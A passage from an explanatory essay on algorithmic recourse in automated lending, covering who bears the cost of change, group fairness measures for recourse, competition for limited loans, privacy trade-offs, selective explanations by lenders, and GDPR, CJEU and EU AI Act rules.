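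The objection is stronger for careers and education than for most loans, because a person who applies for a loan normally has a use for the money. But someone who wants a loan to buy a car for getting to work may need transport more than credit. The objection doesn't support understanding-first explanations, though, because they also start from a decision about a target that is already set.

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) argues for paying less attention to explanations altogether. Whether an explanation is good depends on what the person wants it for. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage because they have no long-term loan history, knowing that reason may be enough to help them improve their chances. To judge whether the decision was fair, they also need to know why loan history counts. It might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might only correlate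 with wealth.

Taylor doubts that automated systems can provide such explanations. It may be impossible to tell which factors made a difference in a complex model, and the model has no reasons of its own. Companies and public bodies would also have to accept far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. Taylor therefore recommends judging systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a response, however the system reached its decisions.

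The first doubt is weaker for counterfactuals than for other explanations, because a lender can always change one value in a file and run its model again. The second is harder to answer, because a counterfactual can show that the imaginary lender penalises a postcode but not whether the penalty is justified. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness, contestability and planning all depend more on showing why a decision is correct than on openness about how the algorithm works. By that standard, the lender would have to justify the penalty as well as disclose it.

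Regulating outcomes would reveal some problems that letters to individuals don't. An auditor who compared refusals across the city could find the postcode penalty even if no applicant had heard of it. But an applicant would not learn from the audit what to do next, or whether the lender had recorded their debt correctly. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes can protect individual autonomy, and Huang and Grote object that proposals of this kind leave out the individual's agency. The two approaches seem to me to serve different purposes, and a regulator could require both.

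### Would it help to give both?

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh say that a decision-maker should always explain the core reasons for a decision, and may add advice on recourse if it labels this as a recommendation. The 65-year-old would then learn that someone ten years younger with the same finances would have got the loan, and that a person of 65 must owe $50,000 less and earn $20,000 more to get the same answer. From the two statements together, the applicant could see how much their finances would have to improve to make up for their age, which neither statement shows alone.

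Separate advice is also useful when every reason concerns something the applicant can change. Suppose the imaginary lender replaced its points with two rules, refusing anyone with less than three years in their job and anyone who owes more than $15,000. The applicant has two years in the job and owes $20,000. Either fact is a correct reason for the refusal, but changing only one of them won't get the applicant the loan. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies language models' explanations of denied requests, relies on the general point that when two or more reasons are each enough for a refusal and have no features in common, an explanation that cites only one of them can't give recourse.

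Lenders may resist sending both the reasons for a decision and advice on how to change it. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) objects that the law requires explanations but not recourse, that applicants generally can't change their credit history or job status, and that advice reveals which features a model uses. The second objection is too strong, because people change jobs and pay down debts. The third is a real drawback for a lender that wants to keep its model secret.

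Telling applicants both why a decision was made and how to change it would end the concealment in the 65-year-old's case, where everyone agrees that age is the core reason, but it might not for the imaginary applicant. A lender with the factory town's data could give income as the core reason, because income is where the applicant falls furthest short compared with all applicants, and recommend a two-year wait, because that is the nearest change. The explanation would be true and the advice workable, but the applicant would still not know that the same file with a different address would have got the loan.

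## Who carries the cost of changing?

Advice on how to get a loan puts the burden of change on the applicant and leaves the lender's model as it is. The imaginary applicant on $50,000 scores 3 and needs 5. They could reach 5 by earning $20,000 more, or the lender could drop its two-point penalty for their postcode. No recourse program can suggest the second option, because it searches only for changes to the applicant's file.

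*On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues, 2020) points out that research on fair prediction usually treats people as fixed and alters the model until its decisions meet some standard of fairness. Recourse methods instead hold the model fixed, for a practical reason. An applicant can't retrain a bank's model and needs to know what to do in the meantime. But the bank can retrain it, so when it sends advice instead, it is also deciding that the applicant should do the work of changing.

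### The apartment fire

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a fire that spread quickly through an apartment building because the materials broke safety regulations. When the tenants ask why it spread, the obvious answer is that it would not have spread if the building had met the regulations. That answer could support a claim for damages, but it gives the tenants nothing to do. To give an actionable explanation, the landlord would have to say that the fire would not have spread if the tenants had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountains. This is true, and the tenants could do it in their next home, but it is absurd as an explanation.

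Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that advice about loans can deflect responsibility. If a bank tells a 65-year-old to owe less and earn more, it suggests that the applicant is responsible for fixing the refusal, even though the bank's model counted their age against them. They think this can happen even with a fair and accurate model. Telling a teacher that they would have got the loan as an engineer ignores employment discrimination, crowded job markets, barriers to retraining and the bank's freedom to lend by type of job. Advice to whole groups may only shift the blame to groups that are themselves marginalised.

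Telling someone what would help does not in itself imply that they are at fault. A physiotherapist who gives exercises to someone hit by a car isn't suggesting that the patient caused the crash. The fire example is persuasive because the landlord broke a rule, gives the advice instead of the real reason, and benefits if the tenants stop asking. If the landlord admitted the breach, paid for the damage and then mentioned the bookshelves, the advice would be harmless.

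Many lenders have done nothing comparable. If an applicant already owes ten times their income, most people would hold the applicant responsible for reducing the debt, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that the responsibility is sometimes the applicant's. Their argument is stronger when nobody has checked the model for bias, because a letter that contains only advice implies that the decision was sound. A letter telling the imaginary applicant to wait two years contains no accusation, but it leaves them nothing to find fault with except their own job history. The same advice would place much less blame on them if the letter also mentioned the postcode penalty. The argument is conceptual, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh did not test how applicants read such letters.

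### Advice that asks too much

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano worry about blame when the change is too large. They describe a would-be pilot with poor eyesight who could qualify only through risky eye surgery. Recommending the surgery suggests that a person who declines it has only themselves to blame. They link this self-blame to Case and Deaton's research on deaths from overdoses, suicide and alcohol among middle-aged white Americans. That research did not study refusal letters, so it is weak evidence that recourse causes this kind of despair, but it is a reason to take the risk seriously.

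Their remedy is a cap on cost. If even the easiest change exceeds the cap, the letter still describes it, but says that recourse does not seem feasible and warns that the change may be excessively costly. An applicant who would need a $420,000 raise should clearly get that letter. Auditors can also count the applicants whose easiest change exceeds the cap. If a model puts many people over it, the problem probably goes beyond those people's choices.

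But somebody has to set the cap and the scale it uses. A $20,000 raise has a distance of 2 when scaled with the factory town's data and 0.8 with the city's. With a cap of 1, an applicant who needed that raise and could change only their income would get a recommendation in the city but not in the town.

The refused person need not do the work alone. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a hospital patient too ill to challenge an insurer, and say that someone who expected to end up in that position might reasonably turn down treatment. They would let relatives, people with power of attorney and court-appointed representatives act for others, and they suggest that the program could then measure how hard recourse is for the representative instead of the patient. This would help people who can't act for themselves, but it also shifts the work to their representatives. If a daughter can easily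 spend twenty hours on the phone, recourse looks easy for her father, and the insurer still pays nothing for her time. A patient without family depends on somebody funding a representative.

They accept that disadvantaged people probably need recourse most often and have the least time, money and energy to use it. They reply that society can tackle insecurity as well, but this doesn't settle who should bear the burden of the changes.

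### Norms about spending and ways of living

Advice can also favour one way of living over another. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh give the example of telling someone to reduce their debt by cutting non-essential spending. Somebody has to decide what is non-essential, and a person who gives to their church or spends on family gatherings may disagree. Advice to put more into a retirement account ranks future security above supporting relatives now.

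Telling an applicant "You would have got the loan with $20,000 less debt" lets them decide what to give up, while "cut non-essential spending" does not. A lender can therefore avoid some of these judgements by saying less about how to make a change. But applicants often need that detail to avoid changes that might not help, such as the new job that pays $20,000 more but resets their length of employment.

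Wording an explanation carefully can't remove a norm that is built into the model. If a lender's model gives points for a retirement account, people who support their parents instead will score lower, however the lender words its explanation.

### What the advice costs elsewhere

A change that helps someone get a loan can harm them in another part of life. Barocas and colleagues describe a person who is considering a new job because it has better health insurance. A lender that has refused them credit tells them to increase their length of employment. Following this advice would mean staying in their current job and missing out on the better insurance.

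Suppose the imaginary applicant is in this position, and the lender has used the factory town's data to recommend a two-year wait. The new job pays the same salary but comes with insurance worth an extra $4,000 a year. Taking it resets their time in the job, so their score falls to 5 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 1 and they need four years to reach 5. If they stay, they get the loan two years sooner but give up $8,000 of insurance. That trade may suit a healthy person who needs a car but be terrible for the parent of a sick child, yet the distance function gives the wait a value of 0.5 for both.

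The side effects can also be good. A raise improves much more than access to credit, so an applicant might sensibly pursue one even when waiting is the nearest change. Barocas and colleagues would like explanations to help people find such benefits and avoid the harms, but a lender does not know what else its applicants are trying to do. It could find out by collecting data about their health, families and plans, perhaps from social media, but Barocas and colleagues call this a "privacy disaster". People who knew a lender was watching might even change or hide their friendships to get better credit.

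### Equal distance and unequal effort

The cost of recourse can also fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, proposed a way to measure this. For a refused person x, they define recourse as the distance to the nearest file that the model h would approve:

r(x) = min d(x, x′), subject to h(x′) = +1

They average r(x) over the refused members of each group and measure unfairness as the difference between the two averages. They then train a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping that difference small. Equalising the advice alone would not work, because a person given a harder plan for the sake of equality could choose an easier one. Changing the model returns part of the burden to the decision-maker.

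They think fairness requires every group to have a comparable ability to improve its position, so that a system can't give one group token recourse while covertly discriminating against it. They reject the complaint that this lowers the standard for disadvantaged people, because those who make it assume the original standard was right.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on four datasets about credit and reoffending, comparing groups such as men and women or people under and over 35. For one common type of model, the difference in recourse between groups fell by 51% to 100% in the training data, but by only 0% to 55% among new people. Accuracy fell by no more than 1%. A lender that checked only its training data could therefore think it had equalised recourse when it had done little for new applicants.

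The measure has no action set, and in the experiments every feature had the same cost, so it can count distances that depend on changes nobody can make. It also ignores what happens after a change. Suppose the imaginary lender has two groups of 100 applicants. It refuses 20 people in group A and 60 in group B, all of them two points short. Measured by income, each is $20,000 from approval, so the groups appear equal. But suppose people in group A immediately put half of any raise towards their debts, while people in group B send the extra money to relatives. A raise of about $13,300 is then enough for someone in group A, because it also pays off about $6,700 of debt, while someone in group B still needs the full $20,000.

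The causal measure that von Kügelgen and colleagues propose detects this difference. It replaces distance with the cost of the lowest-cost successful action in a causal model, which here would include the effect of a raise on debt. Groups are treated equally when their refused members face the same average cost. Because an average hides differences within a group, they add a stricter criterion, that a person's cost should be the same as if they had belonged to the other group. This criterion depends on the disputed counterfactuals about race and gender.

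Von Kügelgen and colleagues also show that recourse can be unequal even when predictions are fair by several standard measures. In their example, two groups have the same average income, but incomes vary more in one of them. A model approves everyone above the average and makes no mistakes. If the standard deviations are $10,000 and $20,000, refused people are on average about $8,000 short in the first group and $16,000 short in the second. The researchers regard this as a violation of equal opportunity, because one group has to work harder for the same result.

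That conclusion depends on the scale. Dividing each shortfall by the group's own standard deviation gives 0.8 for both, and the inequality disappears. A designer might prefer that scale if they think raises are easier to get where incomes vary more, but not if they think an extra dollar is equally hard to earn in both groups.

Neither measure captures effort unless the cost function does. The résumé experiment described earlier suggests that people with Black-sounding names have to send 50% more applications than people with white-sounding names to get the same number of callbacks, but a cost function based only on the size of a raise treats the two searches as equal.

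Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that policies such as subsidies or tax breaks for particular groups may sometimes be a better remedy than changing the model. Taxpayers would then pay part of the cost. That seems reasonable when the inequality comes from wages or housing, but less so when it comes from the lender's own scoring rule.

### People who should not have needed advice

The average cost of recourse among refused people does not reflect how many people a model refuses. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) give an example of two equal-sized groups with the same average cost, where the model refuses 100 people in one group and 1,000 in the other. This counts as fair under the usual measure, although ten times as many people in the second group need recourse. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore multiply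 the average cost by the share of the group that the model refuses.

They also propose a measure called social burden, which counts only qualified people, such as borrowers who would have repaid. It is the share of qualified people the model wrongly refuses, multiplied by the average cost for those refused. Suppose 80 people in each of the imaginary lender's groups would repay, and the lender refuses 8 of them in group A and 40 in group B. The four measures then give different results.

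| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance for refused people | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Average raise needed by refused people, after its effects on debt | $13,300 | $20,000 |
| Average distance over the whole group, with approved people at zero | $4,000 | $12,000 |
| Social burden | $2,000 | $10,000 |

Social burden assumes that a qualified person shouldn't have to change anything, so any effort they make is a result of the model's mistake. This is a good answer to the worry about deflected responsibility. But the measure doesn't count the effort of people the lender correctly refused, however hard it is for them to follow the advice they get. It also requires knowing who would have repaid, which a lender can't observe for people who never got a loan.

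Barrainkua and colleagues argue against judging a model only by the gap between groups, because a designer can close the gap by making the better-off group worse off. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they look at the group with the highest burden. Their training method, MISOB, measures how much each qualified person the model refuses would have to change to be accepted, gives more weight to those who would have to change more, and retrains the model. It doesn't need data on anyone's race or gender during training. They tested it on the Adult dataset with three ways of generating recourse. The table shows the results by race, with burdens in units of distance.

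| Recourse method | Worst group's burden before | Worst group's burden after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 4.56 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 1.28 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| CCHVAE | 6.25 | 4.03 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The worst-off group's burden fell by more than a third in every case, while the gap between groups widened. Accuracy stayed at 81% or 82%. A designer who cares about how the worst-off group fares would judge every case an improvement, while one who cares about equality between groups would judge every case worse.

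This time the model had changed, and much of the improvement came from it approving more qualified people. In the group where it approved the smallest share of them, that share rose from 27% to between 48% and 59%. Fewer qualified people therefore needed advice, which by itself would produce roughly the observed drop in burden, so the advice probably did not become much easier to follow.

These measures also treat recourse as a single attempt. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024), Bell, Fonseca and colleagues instead measure the effort and time people spend per success, including repeated attempts. They are concerned with how much effort it takes to overcome a worse start in life, and propose rewarding effort directly. To do this, a lender would have to measure effort, but an applicant's file usually records only the result.

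### When places are limited

Advice can also fail because other people follow it. Suppose the imaginary lender can make only 50 loans. Thirty applicants score above 5 and twenty score exactly 5, so all of them get a loan. Thirty refused applicants then follow their advice and reach 5, which leaves fifty people tied for the last twenty loans. If the lender draws lots, each has a 40% chance, so on average 12 of the 30 newcomers get a loan and 12 of the original 20 miss out. All 30 newcomers have made the effort to change, but the lender still makes only 50 loans.

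*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) presents a program that accounts for this. It selects which refused applicants should receive advice and what score each should aim for, weighing the average effort required against the share of them who are eventually accepted. In tests on four real and two artificial datasets, its advice could be significantly more likely to work than advice based on the original pass mark. Personal targets achieved the highest success rates but required more effort from applicants. When a low or medium success rate was enough, a common target could often achieve it with less effort.

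The designer has to choose how much cost to accept for each extra success. The program may also withhold advice from somebody who could have reached the old pass mark. Both the cost and the success rate cover only applicants who were initially refused, so neither would include the 12 people who lose their loans in the example.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest instead guaranteeing that advice stays valid until a stated date, even if the rules change for everyone else. This would protect people who spend a year following the advice. But to honour the guarantee for all 30 newcomers, the lender would need to make ten more loans, even if it turned away everyone who had originally scored exactly 5.

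Competition can also widen existing differences. *Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) presents a model in which every rejected candidate can improve, but the candidates selected first determine both the standard of success and the direction in which others must change. In the model, this creates a lasting performance gap even though recourse is open to everyone.

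An applicant who can't get a place with one lender may still get one with another. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) simulates 200 people whom all 15 decision-makers have refused, with 200 places divided unevenly among the decision-makers. For each pairing of person and decision-maker, it calculates the cost c of the easiest change that would lead to approval and converts it into a welfare score of e^(−γc), which falls as the cost rises. It then compares the best assignment possible with the limited places to an ideal in which everyone goes to the decision-maker that is easiest for them to satisfy.

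| Arrangement of places | Credit data | Reoffending data |
|---|---|---|
| Original places | 84.1% of ideal welfare | 83.2% |
| Places moved, with a penalty for moving them | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Places moved freely | 100% | 100% |

The loss in this test arose because places were with the wrong decision-makers, not because there were too few. Its size depends on γ (gamma), which sets how strongly differences in cost affect welfare. The researchers set it to 100. At zero, every assignment is equally good, so there is no loss. On the credit data, the loss was largest at around 1,000. The solution requires a central planner who can assign applicants and move places between lenders, which competing banks don't have.

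Maximising total welfare favours people who are easy to help. When Khotanlou and colleagues gave more weight to those with the lowest welfare, the total on the reoffending data fell by 3.4%, while the lowest individual score doubled from about 0.06 to 0.12. That score covers only people who received a place, so if there were fewer places than people, it could improve while somebody went without one.

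Recourse can burden even people who would have been approved without it. In the economic model in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (2023), decision-makers offer recourse only when it serves their own objectives, and they may impose requirements on applicants they would otherwise have accepted outright. For example, a lender that used to approve a borderline applicant might now ask them to repay $5,000 first. If recourse becomes more productive, decision-makers offer it to some people who previously had no chance, but they also impose requirements on more of the applicants they previously accepted and may make existing offers stricter.

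## Who should make these choices, and what does the law require?

In most of the examples so far, the lender chose the action set, the scale, the baseline and the target, and the applicant saw only the resulting letter. Barocas and colleagues argue that this arrangement is a problem even when the lender means well. To choose well for its applicants, a lender has to know a great deal about them. Whatever it leaves out of the letter gives it power over them, but disclosing more may reveal its model.

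### Knowing enough to give good advice

Whether the imaginary applicant should look for a $20,000 raise or wait two years depends on facts that are not in their file. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out that how easily someone can change jobs may depend on the work available nearby, transport and caring duties at home. Barocas and colleagues add illness, a new baby and plans to go back to school.

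Barocas and colleagues object to gathering such facts from social media. They base the objection on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. Someone who tells friends about a parent's illness does not expect a bank to use the news. The lender can therefore either guess what is best for the applicant, which is paternalistic, or pry to find out, which takes away the autonomy that privacy gives people. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox.

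People sometimes give up privacy for advice without losing autonomy. A client tells a lawyer very private things, hands over important decisions and often can't understand the answers, yet few people would say that hiring a lawyer makes the client less autonomous. Unlike a lender, however, a lawyer must act in the client's interest. An applicant who tells a lender that they can't change jobs because they look after a parent may get better advice, but the lender might also hold this against them.

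*Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) presents a method meant to limit how much people have to reveal. In its example, a bank refuses an applicant who has supplied only basic information. The applicant then supplies more, with a rising burden on their privacy, time or effort, until the bank can give advice they can act on. At each step, the method selects the item with the most explanatory value relative to its burden. On seven public datasets, it needed substantially fewer items than earlier methods and was about as accurate. But someone has to put a number on the burden of each disclosure, which is no easier than putting one on a year of waiting. Applicants who guard their privacy may also get worse advice.

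### Choosing which truth to tell

Even a lender that knows its applicants well has to leave some features out of its letters, because suggesting changes to every one would overwhelm people. Explanations are supposed to return some power to the person refused, but Barocas and colleagues argue that a partial explanation also gives the decision-maker new power to settle every ambiguity about the applicant's preferences as it likes. For instance, a lender that also sells savings accounts has a reason to recommend saving, and the advice will be true if its model counts savings. Automation makes this power harder to notice, because a program writes each letter and the result looks mechanical, even though people made the important decisions when they set the program up.

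*Explanation Hacking* compares the danger to p-hacking in the social sciences. P-hacking means making choices, such as when to stop collecting data or which variables to compare, until a publishable result turns up. Researchers can do this without meaning to. They commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time, so someone who runs 20 independent tests of false ideas has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result.

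One decision by a complex model may have thousands of counterfactuals, so a firm can usually find one that suits it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh warn that the firm could pick explanations that hide bias, or give different ones to different people. The imaginary lender could tell a regulator that the applicant's income was too low and tell the applicant to wait two years. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also mention that people can manipulate counterfactual explanations, but they set that problem aside.

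The comparison with p-hacking is imperfect. A p-hacked finding is often false, so other researchers can expose it by repeating the experiment. The imaginary lender's statements are all true, and rerunning the model will confirm them. The fault is in which true statements the lender chooses to send, so an auditor would have to examine many letters or the rule that produced them.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that designers register their method in advance, as scientists do to guard against p-hacking. Designers would state their assumptions and values, and say whether they aim at understanding, recourse or both. They would then keep to the method even when an explanation does not suit the person who receives it.

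Registration would stop a lender from switching methods between applicants, but the lender could still register a method that suits it. If it knows that comparing each applicant with all applicants usually ranks income first and postcode lower, it can register that comparison and use it consistently for years. Registration therefore works best if someone outside the firm can object to the method before the firm uses it.

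### How many letters give away a model?

The obvious answer to selective disclosure is to disclose more, but lenders want to keep their models secret. All four single changes together reveal how the imaginary lender weighs each feature, but sending only one to each person protects the lender less than it might seem. If the advice is exact, the changed file lies right on the decision boundary, so each letter supplies one equation:

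w₁x′₁ + w₂x′₂ + w₃x′₃ + w₄x′₄ = 5

Here x′₁ to x′₄ are the four features after the recommended change, and w₁ to w₄ are the weights that the lender wants to hide. Finding four unknown weights takes four equations, so four applicants who compare their letters can usually recover the whole scoring rule if they know that it adds up points for each feature. A rival firm can do the same by sending in four invented applications. Recovering a more complicated model would take many more letters. The lender could make its advice less exact by adding a safety margin, but applicants would then have to change more than necessary.

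Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about intellectual property or gaming to resist any remedy that lets people explore the model freely. They still think such remedies are perhaps the most promising way around some of the other difficulties.

### Remedies that leave the lender in charge

At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want the law to require decision-makers to disclose how they generate explanations. This places little burden on a lender and reveals little about its model. Most applicants wouldn't understand a technical description, but a plain one could help. With the factory town's data, the imaginary lender would have to say that it treated a year of waiting as equal to $2,500 of income. An applicant who needs a car this month would see that the lender had undervalued their time and could ask for different advice, although the lender would still decide whether to give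 it.

Barocas and colleagues also suggest fiduciary duties, legal duties to act in the best interests of someone who relies on you. Lawyers owe them to clients, and company officers to their companies. A refused applicant is in a similar position, because they may be unable to work out a sensible plan alone, while the lender may profit from suggesting a particular one. Under such a duty, the lender could not steer an applicant towards an 18% loan rather than a 9% one just because the lender would earn more.

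A fiduciary duty would require the lender to serve the applicant's interests, but the lender would still have to judge what those interests are. It would have to decide, for example, whether getting a raise or waiting is better for the applicant, and for that it would need the private facts that led to the autonomy paradox. Unlike a lawyer, who does not rule on the client's case, the lender also decides the application. It would owe the applicant loyalty when explaining a refusal but not when deciding whether to refuse, and a court might find those two roles hard to separate.

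### Letting the applicant choose

A lender can avoid some of these judgements by offering several plans and letting the applicant choose, using knowledge that the lender lacks. But the lender still decides which plans to offer. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* warns that even a large pool of plans, if made without the person in mind, may contain none that is easy for them.

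Interactive tools let the applicant enter a change and see how the model responds. Barocas and colleagues cite Credit Karma's Credit Score Simulator as an industry example. An applicant who was about to move anyway could test a new postcode, which no designer would have put in a letter. People might give up after a few small adjustments, so Barocas and colleagues suggest starting them off with several different explanations. This remedy gives the applicant the most control, but it also reveals the most about the model, and the applicant needs time and some confidence with numbers to use it.

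Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want to move away from exploring models in real time to explain decisions, although they accept it as a way to find advice. They worry about motivated searching, but this concern applies more to lenders than to applicants. If an applicant searches for evidence against the lender and finds that their postcode made the difference, they have found something true that the lender had a reason to leave out.

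Another option is to ask people what they can change and let the program search for recourse. Budde and colleagues would ask before the program runs, because otherwise its first recommendation may be impossible to follow. They assume that people will answer honestly, since a false answer only gets them unsuitable advice. They note that this could change if governments helped people who had no workable option, because people could then benefit from exaggerating their limits. Honest answers can also put people at a disadvantage, since every feature they rule out leaves the program fewer ways to find recourse.

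People may not be able to describe their own limits. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* says that people can rarely put their preferences into numbers, and Barocas and colleagues doubt that people can list every constraint that matters.

In their main study, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) interviewed 41 people in the United States twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, participants imagined 25 loan refusals and chose between two ways of reversing each one. Participants didn't have to state any weights, because the researchers used these choices to estimate how hard each person found it to change income, credit score, employment, education and the size of the loan. In the second interview, participants faced 15 new refusals, each with a plan that suited their personal weights and another that was closer by plain distance. They chose the personalised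 plan 80.2% of the time.

The researchers also found people's limits by offering them pairs of options. A participant might choose between raising their monthly income from $5,000 to $5,500 and borrowing $9,000 instead of $10,000. If they chose the raise, the interviewer increased it step by step until they preferred the smaller loan or rejected both. Someone who accepted an income of $8,000 but refused $8,500 had a limit between the two. People could often explain a limit once they had reached it. One said they could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Another refused to aim for a credit score above 780 because it would take years of on-time payments.

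Choudhury and colleagues conclude that real applicants could simply specify such limits, but their study did not test this. It shows that people recognise a limit when an offer crosses it, which is easier than listing limits in advance. The 84.37% success rate of their personal models also comes from very few cases. In 337 of the 369 tests, participants found at most one of the two plans acceptable, so there was no choice between acceptable plans for the weights to predict. The models were right in 27 of the other 32, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers also tested the models on the same data they had used to build them.

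The interviews also take two hours each, so a lender with 10,000 refused applicants would need 20,000 hours. A short form that asks people to tick the features they can't change would take far less time, but it would miss limits like the 20% rise in income.

### Panels, appeals and past applicants

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose panels of affected people and experts, which would choose the action set. The panels could also regularly check how far the lender's features have drifted from the qualities that ought to matter. A panel seems well suited to questions of principle. For example, it could rule that no letter may tell people to move house, but that every audit must count the people who could qualify only by moving.

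A panel is less useful for questions about one person, such as whether a particular applicant could get a raise. It also needs money, time and access to the model's features, and whoever appoints its members can influence the result. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that panels respect the rights and knowledge of the people best placed to say what is possible, though they do not claim that panels are infallible.

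One proposed letter lets applicants choose between appealing against errors in their file and making changes by a deadline. The lender still picks which features the letter mentions, and it has to pay staff to handle the appeals.

Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders could also learn from past applicants. Records kept over several years would show what people in similar circumstances did before they were approved. This would replace some of the designer's guesses with evidence about changes people managed to make. But the records would contain more information about people who succeeded than about those who gave up, and a change that was possible for someone with savings or helpful relatives may not be possible for another applicant.

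### A promise to honour the advice

Even well-chosen advice can become outdated, because lenders retrain their models regularly. Barocas and colleagues note that a recession could force a change, as could borrowers who alter their behaviour because of earlier explanations. They report that Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted the law to treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that a lender would have to approve the loan if the applicant made the recommended changes, even if its new model would reject the application.

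Venkatasubramanian and Alfano take two versions of this idea from criminal law. US law bars new rules from retroactively disadvantaging an accused person. By analogy, a lender would honour its advice indefinitely or until a stated date. Under the European principle of *lex mitior*, the milder of the old and new rules applies.

Suppose the imaginary lender advises a two-year wait and then raises its pass mark from 5 to 6. The applicant returns with a score of 5 and gets the loan under either version. If the pass mark falls to 4 instead, they get the loan after one year under *lex mitior*. Some changes are neither stricter nor milder. A new model might drop the postcode penalty but halve the points for years in the job, which would help this applicant and hurt someone from another area who has been in their job for many years. In such cases, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would let each person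 choose between the old rule and the new one.

A promise to approve applicants who follow the advice moves the risk of a new model from the applicant to the lender. That seems fair, since the lender decides when to retrain, but it can be costly. Suppose 100 people follow the advice and borrow $10,000 each, but a recession has raised the share expected to default from 5% to 15%. The lender could lose up to $100,000 on the ten extra defaults it can expect, and may try to recover the money by charging other borrowers more. The 15 people who default may be worse off than if the lender had refused them. A lender that foresees this might set short deadlines or give more demanding advice.

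The promise also has to define what counts as following the advice. Suppose the applicant waits two years as instructed, but their debt rises from $20,000 to $30,000. They score 5 + 4 − 3 − 2 = 4, which fails even the old rule. The counterfactual was true only if everything else stayed the same, but the letter mentioned only their job, so they had no warning about debt. A fair promise would have to state these conditions, so the lender would have to disclose more of its model. Outside advisers such as consultants can't bind the lender, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano say such advisers should warn people that the rules may change.

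### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers some of these choices. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health.

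Article 15 gives people access to the data that a firm holds about them. For automated decisions of this kind, they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in a case about a phone contract.

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic, and the agency cited trade secrecy. It had told the customer her score and said that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court found this insufficient in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency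 had done enough.

The customer challenged that decision before another Austrian court, which asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed, among other things, the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let her check the result, the agency would also have to list scores it calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, she could have recalculated her own score, and the agency would have had almost no choice about what to disclose.

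The CJEU ruled on February 27, 2025 that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, because most people could not follow it. Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that the Court said it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The Court therefore accepts counterfactual explanations as one suitable method but does not require them.

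This approach gives people something they can read, but it also restores some of the firm's power to select, because someone has to decide which factors go into a short explanation, while a complete formula includes them all. According to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the ruling provides for private proceedings when trade secrets stand in the way of disclosure, so the firm can't settle the matter just by calling its model a secret.

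The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a separate right to demand an explanation from an organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human made based on the system's output.

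It is uncertain whether applicants can already use this right. An edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 86* that predates recent amendments gives its starting date as August 2, 2026. An EU law known as the AI Omnibus, published on July 24, 2026, then changed the timetable. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act as a whole still became applicable on August 2, but the first three sections of Chapter III will not apply to systems such as credit scoring until December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same later date.

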